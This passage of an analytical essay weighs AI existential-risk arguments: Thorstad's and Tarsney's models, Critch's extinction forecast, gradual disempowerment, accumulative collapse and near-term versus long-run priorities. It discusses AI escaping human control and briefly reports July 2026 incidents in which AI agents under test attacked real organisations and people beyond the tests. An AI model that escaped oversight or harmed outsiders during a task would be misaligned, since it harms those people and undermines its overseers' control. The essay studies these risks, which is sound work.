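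*Extinction risk and longtermism* gives three reasons why AI might fit a time of perils better than nuclear war does. The essay calls nuclear war a "state risk" because the risk lasts as long as the weapons exist. The arrival of superintelligent AI may instead be a "transition risk", which largely ends if people get through it. Superintelligent AI may also be impossible, in which case the risk would never arise. And if a benign system gained a permanent advantage over all competitors, it might neutralise the other dangers too.

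The second of these lowers the expected risk from AI but doesn't protect humanity from pandemics or war. The first lasts only if later systems don't bring new dangers, and they may well bring them as long as companies compete to replace their agents with more capable ones. Long-run safety would therefore depend mostly on the third, which requires a system powerful enough to stop everyone else from causing a catastrophe. Lock-in of that kind would itself be a catastrophe if the system's values were bad.

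Suppose there is an even chance that people build such a system within two centuries, an even chance that it is benign if they do, and a one-in-five chance that it then keeps all risks very low for good. The chance of lasting safety by this route is then 5 per cent. All three figures are guesses, but none is extreme, and anyone who puts the total at one in a million would have to defend at least one very confident claim about the future of technology.

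### How small a chance of safety is enough?

*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a probability of 5 or 10 per cent that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. To use such a figure in Thorstad's model, we can assume that the risk is 20 per cent per century and will either stay there for good or fall to 0.01 per cent after a dangerous period. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

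| Probability that the risk will fall | Falls after two centuries | Falls after ten centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 century | 0.1 century |
| 0.5% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 80 | 13.5 |

Someone who gives the two-century case a 5 per cent chance should therefore value the cut about eighty times as highly as someone who is certain that the risk will never fall. The value stays below two-tenths of a century only if that chance is below about 0.06 per cent. People have been bad at predicting AI ten years ahead, so it is hard to see what could justify that much confidence about the next two hundred years.

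A reader of *Extinction risk and longtermism* asked why the figure should be 5 per cent and not 0.5 or 50. The reply was that the figure was a subjective judgement and that 0.5 per cent seemed too low. This is a weakness, because the choice changes the answer in the table's first column by a factor of nearly ninety. Thorstad has reason to complain when people offer a number instead of explaining how risk would fall. But doubts about the explanations don't justify a probability of zero, and even 0.5 per cent would multiply the value of the cut by nine.

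Uncertainty about a constant risk makes the effective rate fall over time, but it doesn't make cutting this century's risk more valuable. A given proportional cut is worth fv at every possible level of constant risk, so its average value is also fv. If the risk is low enough for humanity to have a long future, there is little danger to remove this century. The large values in the table arise only if the risk itself is high now and falls later.

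This makes it more important to know why the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project didn't extend this century's risk from AI over the next thousand years. If they expect one dangerous transition, then on their own view, work on AI safety this century could be extremely valuable. If they are merely unsure whether AI is dangerous, their forecasts support no more than the simple model does, unless they also expect the future to grow more valuable.

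Eight centuries of human life is an enormous benefit, but it is far less than the astronomical values that some longtermists claim. To reach those values, they have to assume a later risk far below 0.01 per cent or a far larger population. Bostrom estimates that the accessible universe could support 10^52 lives. Even if that estimate has only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being right, the expected number is 10^48. If the chance that lasting safety is possible is one in ten, and the chance of surviving other dangers until then is also one in ten, the expected number falls only to 10^46. Thorstad's corrections would have to reduce that number by a factor of about 10^36 to bring it close to the eight billion people alive today.

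### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Christian Tarsney's model, which Thorstad describes and modifies, shows in detail how such arguments work. It compares two ways to spend a million dollars. One is certain to produce 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. If it does, people then settle the stars in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and each settled star is worth 5 per cent as much as the Earth today. The expansion continues until a catastrophe ends it, and the chance of such a catastrophe is the same every year.

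The second option has the higher expected value if the yearly chance of that catastrophe is below 0.0135 per cent, or about 1.3 per cent per century. Thorstad then assumes slower settlers, who take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on to a star about five light years away, and so spread at a two-hundredth of the speed of light. The yearly risk then has to be below 0.00145 per cent, almost ten times lower.

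The threshold moves by less than the speed does because the value of the expansion is so sensitive to risk. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, so the expected value of the settlements is proportional to 1/r⁴, and a risk ten times lower makes them ten thousand times more valuable. This is why one commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism* preferred Tarsney's work to Thorstad's, since Tarsney considers a range of possible values for the risk. If there is a 99 per cent chance that the yearly risk is ten times the original threshold and a 1 per cent chance that it is a tenth of it, the second option is worth about a hundred times as much as the first. Nearly all of that value comes from the less likely case.

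The probability that the money makes any difference is far smaller still. The figures for the stars and the threshold imply that the million dollars raises humanity's chance of surviving the millennium by only about one in fifty trillion. Many people would refuse to give up 10,000 certain years of healthy life for so small an increase, however many stars were at stake. Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for letting tiny probabilities of vast value decide what to do.

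Fanaticism has stranger implications than those involving space settlement. If 10^46 lives are at stake in expectation, a one-in-10^20 chance of saving them is worth 10^26 lives in expectation, far more than saving everyone now alive for certain. If someone allows even a tiny chance of infinite value, expected value can no longer help compare actions, because every action, including buying bed nets, has some chance of leading to it. Thorstad adds that humans may be unable to create infinite value, since they can reach only a finite part of the universe.

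Ignoring all tiny probabilities also has problems. A company that ignored any risk below one in a million could run an AI agent a billion times, with a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe per run, and cause a hundred catastrophes on average. Another response is to cap how much the size of the future can count. With a low enough cap, the possibility of settling other stars makes little difference, but an extra billion lives also stop mattering once enough people exist.

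*Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that longtermists don't need to rely on tiny probabilities, because a 5 or 10 per cent chance of lasting safety isn't tiny. That answers part of the objection. The other part is about the chance that a particular effort will change the outcome, which depends on the size of the effort. A worldwide programme that cut a 20 per cent risk by a tenth would raise the chance of survival by two percentage points, which isn't tiny. A donor who paid for a millionth of the programme would raise that chance by about two in a hundred million. It would be strange to call each donation fanatical if the programme as a whole was sensible. The objection is much stronger against a plan that would have only a one-in-a-trillion chance of working even if everyone joined in.

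## Can industrial and systemic change cause a catastrophe without a rogue agent?

Thorstad's model assigns each century a level of risk without specifying the cause. Several researchers argue that AI could lead humanity to die out, or lose its say over the future, even if every machine did what its owner wanted, because companies and governments would come to need people less and less. If they are right, learning to control AI agents would prevent the catastrophe people usually imagine, in which an agent escapes human control, but would remove only part of the danger.

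### An economy that can run without people

Andrew Critch set out the bleakest version of this argument in 2024. He assumes that developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that people have kept control of it. The argument then has five steps:

1. Machines can do any human job on request, so companies automate one industry after another.
2. In time, the automated industries can supply one another with everything they need. Mines sell metal to robot factories, for example, and the robots dig new mines. This economy needs people neither as workers nor as customers.
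3. Competition rewards the companies and countries that automate most and punishes those that hold back.
4. A minority of people, which Critch puts at 1 to 10 per cent, tolerate the change, and they gain power as the machine economy grows.
5. Pollution, the loss of resources or armed conflict eventually kills everyone, including the people who went along with it.

Critch calls accepting that machines will replace humanity "successionism". He thinks more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, would be content with human extinction if it served some other goal. He bases this estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not on a survey, and people who say such things might not act on them.

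Obedient machines don't protect against this kind of catastrophe, because they can obey people who don't care whether humanity survives. People can also die without anyone ordering it. If thousands of companies each tell their machines to build on the best farmland, food can become scarce even though the machines follow every instruction correctly.

A small minority could become dominant fairly quickly if its part of the economy grew faster than the rest. If machine-run companies started with 5 per cent of the economy and grew by 30 per cent a year while everything else grew by 3 per cent, they would make up more than half after about thirteen years. If taxes or laws held both parts to the same growth rate, their share would stay at 5 per cent. So the argument depends more on whether everyone else limits this growth in time than on how many successionists there are.

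Critch proposes protecting industries that serve people rather than machines, such as health care, farming, education and entertainment. Companies in these industries have a commercial interest in keeping people alive, and he wants them to become rich enough from AI to defend that interest. He works on AI for health care, so his argument also supports his own business.

### Critch's forecast

Critch gives humanity about a 15 per cent chance of surviving the development of AI. The other 85 per cent consists of two separate forecasts.

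| Route to extinction | Probability | Most likely time for extinction to become inevitable | Probability in that period | Last deaths, if it becomes inevitable then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of one of the first AGI systems | 35% | Before 2030 | 28% | Before 2040 |
| Gradual handover of the economy | A further 50% | 2030–2040 | 40% | 2040–2050 |

(In a reply to a reader, Critch gives 44 per cent for the handover between 2030 and 2040, but he describes it as 80 per cent of 50, which is 40.)

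Probabilities can be added only if the events can't both happen. Critch defines his categories so that they don't overlap. If an uncontrolled AI kills everyone by taking over industry, he counts the extinction under loss of control. His 50 per cent covers only cases in which people keep control of the first AGI systems and die out anyway.

Critch's forecast for the industrial route is more pessimistic than it looks, because the 50 per cent is a share of all cases. In his forecast, humanity avoids the first danger in 65 per cent of cases, and in 50 of those 65 it dies out later. The chance of extinction after getting safely through the arrival of AGI is therefore about 77 per cent. Misreading the 50 per cent as that chance would give a total risk of 67.5 per cent instead of 85.

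These figures are Critch's own judgement. He draws on years of AI research and more than a decade of private forecasting practice, but he doesn't derive the 50 per cent from a model or a record of similar events. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was far less worried, giving a 5 per cent chance of AI directly killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, even with rapid progress. Some of those experts may not have counted a slow industrial process as a direct cause, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

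The forecast also describes a single transition. It implies a risk of at least 8 per cent a year during the 2030s for a world that reaches 2030 safely, but it gives no yearly rate that we could extend over a thousand years.

### Faster ways to die, and protection without power

One reader of Critch's argument doubted that industry would ever kill everyone. The reader argued that technology advanced enough to run an economy without people would also make extremely destructive weapons possible, and that attack might be much easier than defence. Even if people could control their AI systems, someone would probably use such a weapon, deliberately or by accident, long before pollution or hunger killed everyone.

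Critch agreed that loss of control is the more likely cause of extinctions completed within about ten years. His industrial forecast extends to 2050, which leaves time for a slower process. This only partly answers the objection, because a weapon could also end the slower process early. But Critch already includes armed conflict among the ways the handover could kill people, so his disagreement with the reader may partly be about what to call the cause. The difference matters for prevention, because protecting farms and hospitals would do little to stop an engineered disease.

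The same reader asked how human industries could stay protected once people had no economic, political or military power to enforce that protection. Critch replied that they couldn't. He thinks people must keep some power over machines to survive, almost by definition, and that health care is useful because people still influence it as customers. His plan would therefore preserve power people already have, but wouldn't help them regain it after losing it.

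Another reader pointed out that machines can multiply much faster than people, so anything made only for humans would soon be a tiny part of the economy. People would then survive only if those who controlled the machines chose to share the benefits. Even if they did, humanity might be left safe on Earth but with little influence over anything else. Some people would count that as an existential catastrophe under the wider definition.

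Another, more hopeful objection was that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction, so the main difficulty may be getting them to agree that it is coming and what to do about it. AI could help with both, and a gradual process would leave years to use that help. This seems to be the strongest reason to doubt the 50 per cent figure. Its weakness is that people can all oppose extinction while each has good reason to take the next step towards it.

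### Institutions that no longer depend on people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone wants humanity replaced. They start by asking why economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people reasonably well.

Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or refusing to buy a product. These institutions also can't work without people. Employers pay wages because they need workers. Governments have built schools and extended political rights partly because they need educated taxpayers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that we overlook it because it has always existed.

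In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did most of the work, that income would by default stop going to workers. They would then have less to spend, and their strikes would no longer hurt anyone. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to keep voters happy, and one with automated security forces would have less reason to fear them.

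Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. The comparison partly supports the mechanism. AI's effect could be weaker in a long-established democracy, which would start with courts, parties and elections that many oil states never had. It could also be stronger, because oil states still need human police and officials.

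Attempts to fix one institution can put more strain on another. If AI takes people's jobs, the obvious remedy is for the government to tax the profits from AI and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for income, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. The payments might continue for centuries, but citizens would have little leverage if the government decided to cut them.

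Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people may be richer than ever while their share of the economy and their influence over it shrink towards nothing. In the more severe one, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can't afford even basic necessities. Even the milder outcome could be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

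Early signs could also be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages rise while machines take over some tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Someone who judged the danger by average pay would become less worried just before people lost their bargaining power.

### Small disruptions and a final shock

Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that could cause a catastrophe without any dramatic event, while Kasirzadeh's version ends in a collapse. She calls an existential risk *decisive* if it arrives as one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. In an *accumulative* risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes it to collapse permanently.

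Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. By then, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to agree on basic facts. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments watch their citizens closely, and respond to resistance with more surveillance. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

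In the 2040 scenario, the attack sets off a chain of failures because the institutions that would normally contain them have already weakened. In a healthier society, engineers would restore the power and people would follow emergency instructions.

Gradual weakening can lead to sudden collapse when one system's failure brings down others. Suppose each failed system brings down R others on average. If R is below 1, a single failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) failures in total, which is two when R is 0.5, ten when R is 0.9 and a hundred when R is 0.99. If R is above 1, a failure can keep spreading until few systems are left to bring down. R could rise from 0.5 to 0.9 over many years, most of the way to the threshold of 1, while accidents became only somewhat larger.

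The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh illustrates this pattern with banking. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system kept absorbing shocks, and few failures were serious enough to prompt stricter rules. By the time reserves were too low, the banks were so closely connected that trouble at some threatened the rest.

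Under accumulative risk, there may be no serious AI accident until it is too late, so people who expect one to frighten governments into acting in time may be wrong. Vredenburgh recommends testing the whole system's resilience instead, as central banks now do when they calculate how banks would cope with a sudden shock.

It is less clear that such a collapse would be existential. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how a collapse could reach every country, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Her scenario makes a better case for a global disaster than for a permanent one, unless the final wars killed everyone or left a regime that nobody could remove.

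### When damage raises the next period's risk

Accumulation also changes how risk adds up over time, because people can get through a decade without a collapse and still enter the next one in a weaker state. If the chances of collapse were independent, getting through one decade would leave the next decade's risk unchanged.

Suppose every decade brings one serious disruption, such as a major cyberattack or a market crash, and the risk of collapse in the first decade is 1 per cent. The table compares four societies. In the first, disruptions do no lasting damage. In the second, each disruption adds one percentage point to the risk, but half of all outstanding damage is repaired before the next decade begins. In the third, each disruption also adds one percentage point, but none of the damage is repaired. In the fourth, the damage compounds, and each disruption multiplies the next decade's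 risk by 1.5.

| Effect of each disruption | Risk in the tenth decade | Total over 50 years | Over 100 years | Over 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting damage | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 26% |
| Adds 1 point, half of the damage repaired | 2% | 7.8% | 16.6% | 44% |
| Adds 1 point, nothing repaired | 10% | 14.2% | 43.5% | 99.5% |
| Multiplies the risk by 1.5 | 38% | 12.6% | 73% | 100% |

Repair greatly reduces the risk. Regularly removing half of the damage keeps the risk from rising above 2 per cent per decade. Self-reinforcing damage is hard to recognise early because its total is slightly lower than that of steadily growing damage for the first fifty years, although it is much higher after a century.

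A clean record is therefore less reassuring than usual. After fifty years without a collapse, the society with no lasting damage still faces a 1 per cent risk in the next decade, while the one that repairs nothing faces 6 per cent. Neither has had a collapse, so telling them apart would require measuring the damage itself.

Early prevention is also worth more when damage lasts. If the society that repairs nothing could prevent the first disruption, its total risk of collapse over the century would fall from 43.5 to 37.8 per cent, because the risk would be one percentage point lower in every later decade. If the society with no lasting damage removed all of one decade's risk, its total would fall by only about 0.9 points. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much a real disruption raises the risk of collapse, but the comparison doesn't depend on their exact size.

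### Would people notice and repair the damage?

The strongest criticism of these scenarios is that they leave out most of the ways societies correct harmful trends. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes the danger worse. Societies also produce feedback that slows such trends. Workers organise, voters change their minds, some countries refuse to follow others, and people who feel pushed to use a technology may turn against it. Jedlička finds it implausible that society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

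Jedlička adds that people respond to what they believe is happening, which can change the outcome. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI will take everyone's job could start a political conflict long before AI could take those jobs. He calls such a break a "social singularity". It might stop gradual disempowerment, but it could also be dangerous in itself.

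Governments have acted before to stop a slow, invisible harm that built up from millions of ordinary purchases. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, recalls that in 1974 scientists proposed that the chemicals used in refrigerators might be destroying the ozone layer. Governments signed a treaty to phase them out in 1987. However, manufacturers could keep selling refrigerators that used other chemicals, while limiting the use of AI might require companies and countries to give up a large advantage over their rivals.

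Jedlička's claim that the scenarios include only reinforcing feedback goes slightly too far. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk shows temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and regulation at some length. They argue that these defences will weaken as institutions stop needing people. A strike, for example, works because the employer can't easily replace the strikers. None of these writers estimates how strong the resistance would be compared with the pressure to automate, but both sides give a reason to expect resistance to work better early than late.

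Rules applied to one decision at a time would also miss a slow build-up of risk. Vredenburgh discusses the precautionary principle, which is roughly that decision-makers should avoid any policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Suppose a regulator blocks every use of AI that adds more than 0.01 per cent to the risk of catastrophe. The regulator would allow a thousand uses that each add 0.005 per cent, and together they would add almost 5 per cent. The regulator could avoid this by judging all the uses together, but the principle doesn't specify how many decisions to group, and people who want a particular system will prefer to have it judged alone.

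Later writers have continued to develop gradual scenarios. Jedlička describes a 2025 account by Krook in which society hands more and more decisions to AI until it passes a point of no return, without people ever challenging the machines. He also cites a 2025 model of self-improving AI by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, which assumes that nothing outside the system except limited resources disrupts its progress. Both assume there is no opposition, so neither is evidence about whether people would resist.

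### Accidents in connected systems

Some harm can occur without a long decline or a bad incentive. According to Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which Chin applies to AI, we should expect serious accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complex means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled means that a problem in one part reaches the next before people can step in. Such a system can fail even when every component seems to work as intended.

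As more AI systems are connected, the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If each pair independently had a one in 100,000 chance each year of interacting disastrously, the yearly risk would be 0.045 per cent with ten systems and about 4.8 per cent with a hundred. Testing each system separately would not reveal this risk.

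The best-documented example is the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010. A single large order to sell contracts linked to American share prices led high-frequency trading programs to sell as well. Share indices plunged, wiping out almost $1 trillion in value, and recovered, all in less than half an hour. Traders had handed their work to algorithms over a period of years, and that gradual change made the sudden crash possible.

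The crash is good evidence that automated systems can magnify one another's reactions. It is weak evidence of existential danger, because nobody died, prices recovered almost at once, and a fall in prices is far easier to reverse than a famine.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can also spread a failure by communicating, though people managed to contain it.

There is also some early evidence that AI can pass on cultural patterns that nobody chose to preserve. Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People shared its conversations widely, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Models from other companies could then easily slip into similar behaviour, though the harm was small.

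There is much less evidence that people are losing power overall. Labour's share of American income was stable over the long run, which suggests that the economic part of the process had hardly begun in the years those figures cover. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, including AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. The case for gradual disempowerment would become much stronger if these measures rose for years while people's ability to reverse decisions fell, and weaker if they rose but people still regularly overruled AI systems.

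### Early causes and late outcomes

Most of these dangers are near-term in one sense and long-term in another, so the table lists separately when each process starts, when its worst harm occurs, and when people could last prevent that harm.

| Process | When it starts | When the worst harm falls | When it becomes too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident in connected systems | Already happening | Within minutes or days | Often never, because people can recover |
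| Accumulative collapse | Already under way, if Kasirzadeh is right | After a later shock, at an unknown date | When damage has outrun society's ability to repair it |
| Gradual disempowerment | As AI replaces workers, officials and soldiers | Perhaps decades later | When people have lost the leverage to reverse it |
| Critch's industrial extinction | After AGI, probably in the 2030s | By 2050 | Mostly between 2030 and 2040 |

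Accumulative collapse and gradual disempowerment are the clearest cases of a process that starts long before the catastrophe it causes. Critch's process would be quicker, but even he expects up to twenty years between the point when extinction becomes inevitable and the last death. People might still have jobs, hospitals and elections during that time, so anyone who waited for obvious harm before acting would be too late to prevent extinction.

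The processes also require different levels of AI capability. Critch's begins only when machines can do all human work, while Kasirzadeh's can begin with ordinary systems for surveillance, trading and propaganda. Vredenburgh infers from this that even if AI stopped improving for technical reasons, society could keep becoming more fragile as companies and governments put existing systems to more uses.

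## How should effort be divided between near-term and long-run risks?

Some of the work to prevent a distant catastrophe has to start early, because the causes of that catastrophe may already be present. But money, researchers and legislators' time are limited, so someone has to decide how much should go to harm that AI is doing now or will do within a few years, and how much to dangers that may be decades or centuries away.

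Two detailed cases for prioritising near-term risks appeared in 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to how much attention hypothetical superintelligence receives. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. In their view, its benefits and harms arise when people put it to use, which gives governments and companies many chances to influence the result. If so, they think inequality, job losses and the concentration of power matter far more than a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. They consider these systemic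 harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential, so they disagree with Kasirzadeh.

### Harm that is already happening

Present harms are certain, and they fall on people we can identify. If a hiring system rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity, she has lost a job and can name the company responsible, whereas nobody can yet say who would be harmed by a loss of control over AI in 2090. Loi and colleagues add that many present harms violate rights, and that on some moral views larger benefits elsewhere can't make up for that. They object to calculations that include a nearly infinite number of future people, because even a 1 per cent chance of affecting those people would then outweigh anything that happens today.

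*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy countries for presenting extinction as the most important risk while people in poorer countries already suffer from problems such as organised misinformation.

The case for preventing catastrophe doesn't depend on astronomical numbers, though the objection to them is fair. A 1 per cent chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive today within a decade would mean 80 million expected deaths, and those people have rights too. Also, even when a harm is certain, a measure against it may not reduce it. For example, an audit that finds bias in a hiring system helps nobody if the company ignores the result.

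Rights still limit how far anyone can take such calculations. A government that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits because of a faulty algorithm can't excuse itself by pointing to its spending on AI safety research. Rights therefore justify a minimum of near-term work, whatever the long-run risk, but they don't determine how to divide effort beyond that minimum.

### Testing and correcting measures

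With present harms, unlike extinction, people can try out a measure and change it if it doesn't work. *AI as Normal Technology* uses self-driving cars as an example. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after it lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think that poor safety helped cause these commercial failures, and that the threat of losing a licence kept companies in check.

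However, their own example of social media shows that near-term harm can also be hard to test. Tracing a social problem to the algorithm that chooses what people see is much harder than tracing a car crash to a faulty product. Research on the effects of these algorithms remains inconclusive, and regulators have been slow to act. But people can already test some precautions against loss of control, for instance with switch-off drills in hospitals. This is a good reason to prefer testable measures, including ones aimed at long-run dangers.

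Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary testing to prevent much of the danger from misaligned AI. A robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would fail long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. The incidents of July 2026 partly support this, because they happened during tests and gave developers a chance to respond. But the agents attacked real organisations and people outside the tests, and testing is a weaker safeguard if it can itself cause serious harm.

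### Can anyone steer risks this uncertain?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that estimates of AI catastrophe are good enough to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from many past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Loi and colleagues object to treating experts' personal judgements as if they were frequencies observed in repeated trials, such as coin tosses.

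*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could show whether it is. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and later measurements settled the matter. By contrast, more observation would do little to settle whether a nuclear war will happen.

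But anyone who had to act before those measurements would still have faced a 2 per cent risk. The distinction makes research more valuable, because a few good observations could remove most of the uncertainty, and Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on AI risks. It also affects how risk adds up over time, because a yearly risk that may be zero should not be compounded as if its average were the known rate.

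The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, defends acting on rough estimates. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one could kill the patient. Criminal courts make the opposite choice, letting some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks AI catastrophe should be treated like a possible heart attack, so people need much stronger evidence to dismiss the danger than to take it seriously. He adds that doing nothing is also a choice, and that decision-makers often have to rely on rough and disputed probabilities.

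Price's principle is a good answer to people who dismiss the danger because it is uncertain, but it doesn't show which measures would help. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few companies might make a superintelligent system easier to contain, but it would also concentrate power and leave many products dependent on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all. Doctors know which tests to run on a patient with chest pain, but people disagree about whether some of the main proposals for AI would raise or lower the risk. This disagreement is the most serious part of the argument from uncertainty.

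### Do distant dangers crowd out present ones?

Another argument is that talk of extinction helps AI companies. Loi and colleagues say that superintelligence doesn't threaten a company's business, because its profits are safe if the technology stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Companies can look responsible by funding research on distant dangers while avoiding accountability for harm they cause today. The position paper also points to money and influence. Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and in 2022 its fellowship programme placed Max Katz with the US senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

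This shows that people worried about extinction had access to policymakers, but not that they displaced other work. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about the surge of investment in AI, which some critics blame on talk of existential risk. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT created the interest, and faster development then made more people worry. The paper accepts that talk of existential risk may distract from other problems, especially when people discuss only future systems and play down present harm.

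California's AI safety bill also complicates the claim that companies benefit from these warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor say that its opponents included self-interested companies, as well as scholars who thought the government was exceeding its authority. Although warnings about catastrophe may sometimes help companies avoid rules, they can also lead to rules that companies fight.

The best direct evidence on distraction concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 in the United States. All three took place between February and June 2024, with samples balanced for gender and political ideology.

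The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group saw five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. A second saw five about AI's immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. For consistency, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

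The table shows how existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
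| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Participants in every group of the third study thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which was not quite statistically significant after the adjustment. The third study found no such fall. Its published p-value implies a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the change, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely, though a small one is possible.

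These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But five headlines are much less exposure than years of news coverage. Participants could also rate one danger as more worrying without rating another as less worrying, whereas a legislature that spends a month on one bill can't spend that month on others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Researchers could test this by tracking how parliaments and foundations divide their time and money before and after a surge in warnings.

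### The case for the long run

People usually argue for working on long-run risks because of their scale. Thorstad's work shows that the value of the future depends heavily on whether risks decline later, but even without counting future generations, the possible loss is larger than almost any other.

The case for working on long-run risks also assumes that they are neglected. The first researcher to study a problem can usually achieve more than the thousandth, so an extra million dollars should go further where few people are working. It is less clear whether long-run AI risk is still neglected, since large companies, foundations and governments now fund work on it. Critics add that much of this money is wasted, because nobody can study the safety of systems that don't yet exist.

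Neglect is easier to judge for specific topics. Narayanan and Kapoor say that safety research concentrates on what models can do, and that there is very little research on how criminals and other attackers actually use them. Loi and colleagues describe a possible route to collapse in which human rights violations weaken democracy, countries stop cooperating, and humanity can no longer deal with existential threats. They suspect that long-run research neglects such routes because these are harder to model. If they are right, someone who cares only about the distant future might still do best to fund work on democratic institutions.

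Irreversibility is a stronger reason for caution. A city that buys a faulty system for detecting benefit fraud can stop using it and repay the people it accused. People can't reverse extinction, and may be unable to reverse a loss of control over AI. This justifies spending more on prevention than the probability and immediate damage alone would suggest. But precautions can also be hard to reverse, and a safety measure that locked in a bad government could itself cause a permanent loss. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan warn that emergency controls on AI could permanently expand government power.

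The decisive period may also be close. If people will build AI within ten years that could escape their control, the effort to secure the distant future has to happen in those ten years. Preventing loss of control would then be near-term work, even though most of its benefits might come later. Someone who saw only a 10 per cent chance of such AI being built by then would still have reason to do some of the work now, because much of it would be useless once the AI existed.

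Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly even if its abilities improve quickly, because organisations need time to adopt it. In a 2026 essay, they separate that claim from misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for a hospital or bank to reorganise. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called the framework correct and useful unless there is some future discontinuity, for example through AI systems that improve themselves. Their case for near-term priority is therefore weaker for anyone who thinks such a discontinuity is reasonably likely.

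### Three measures compared

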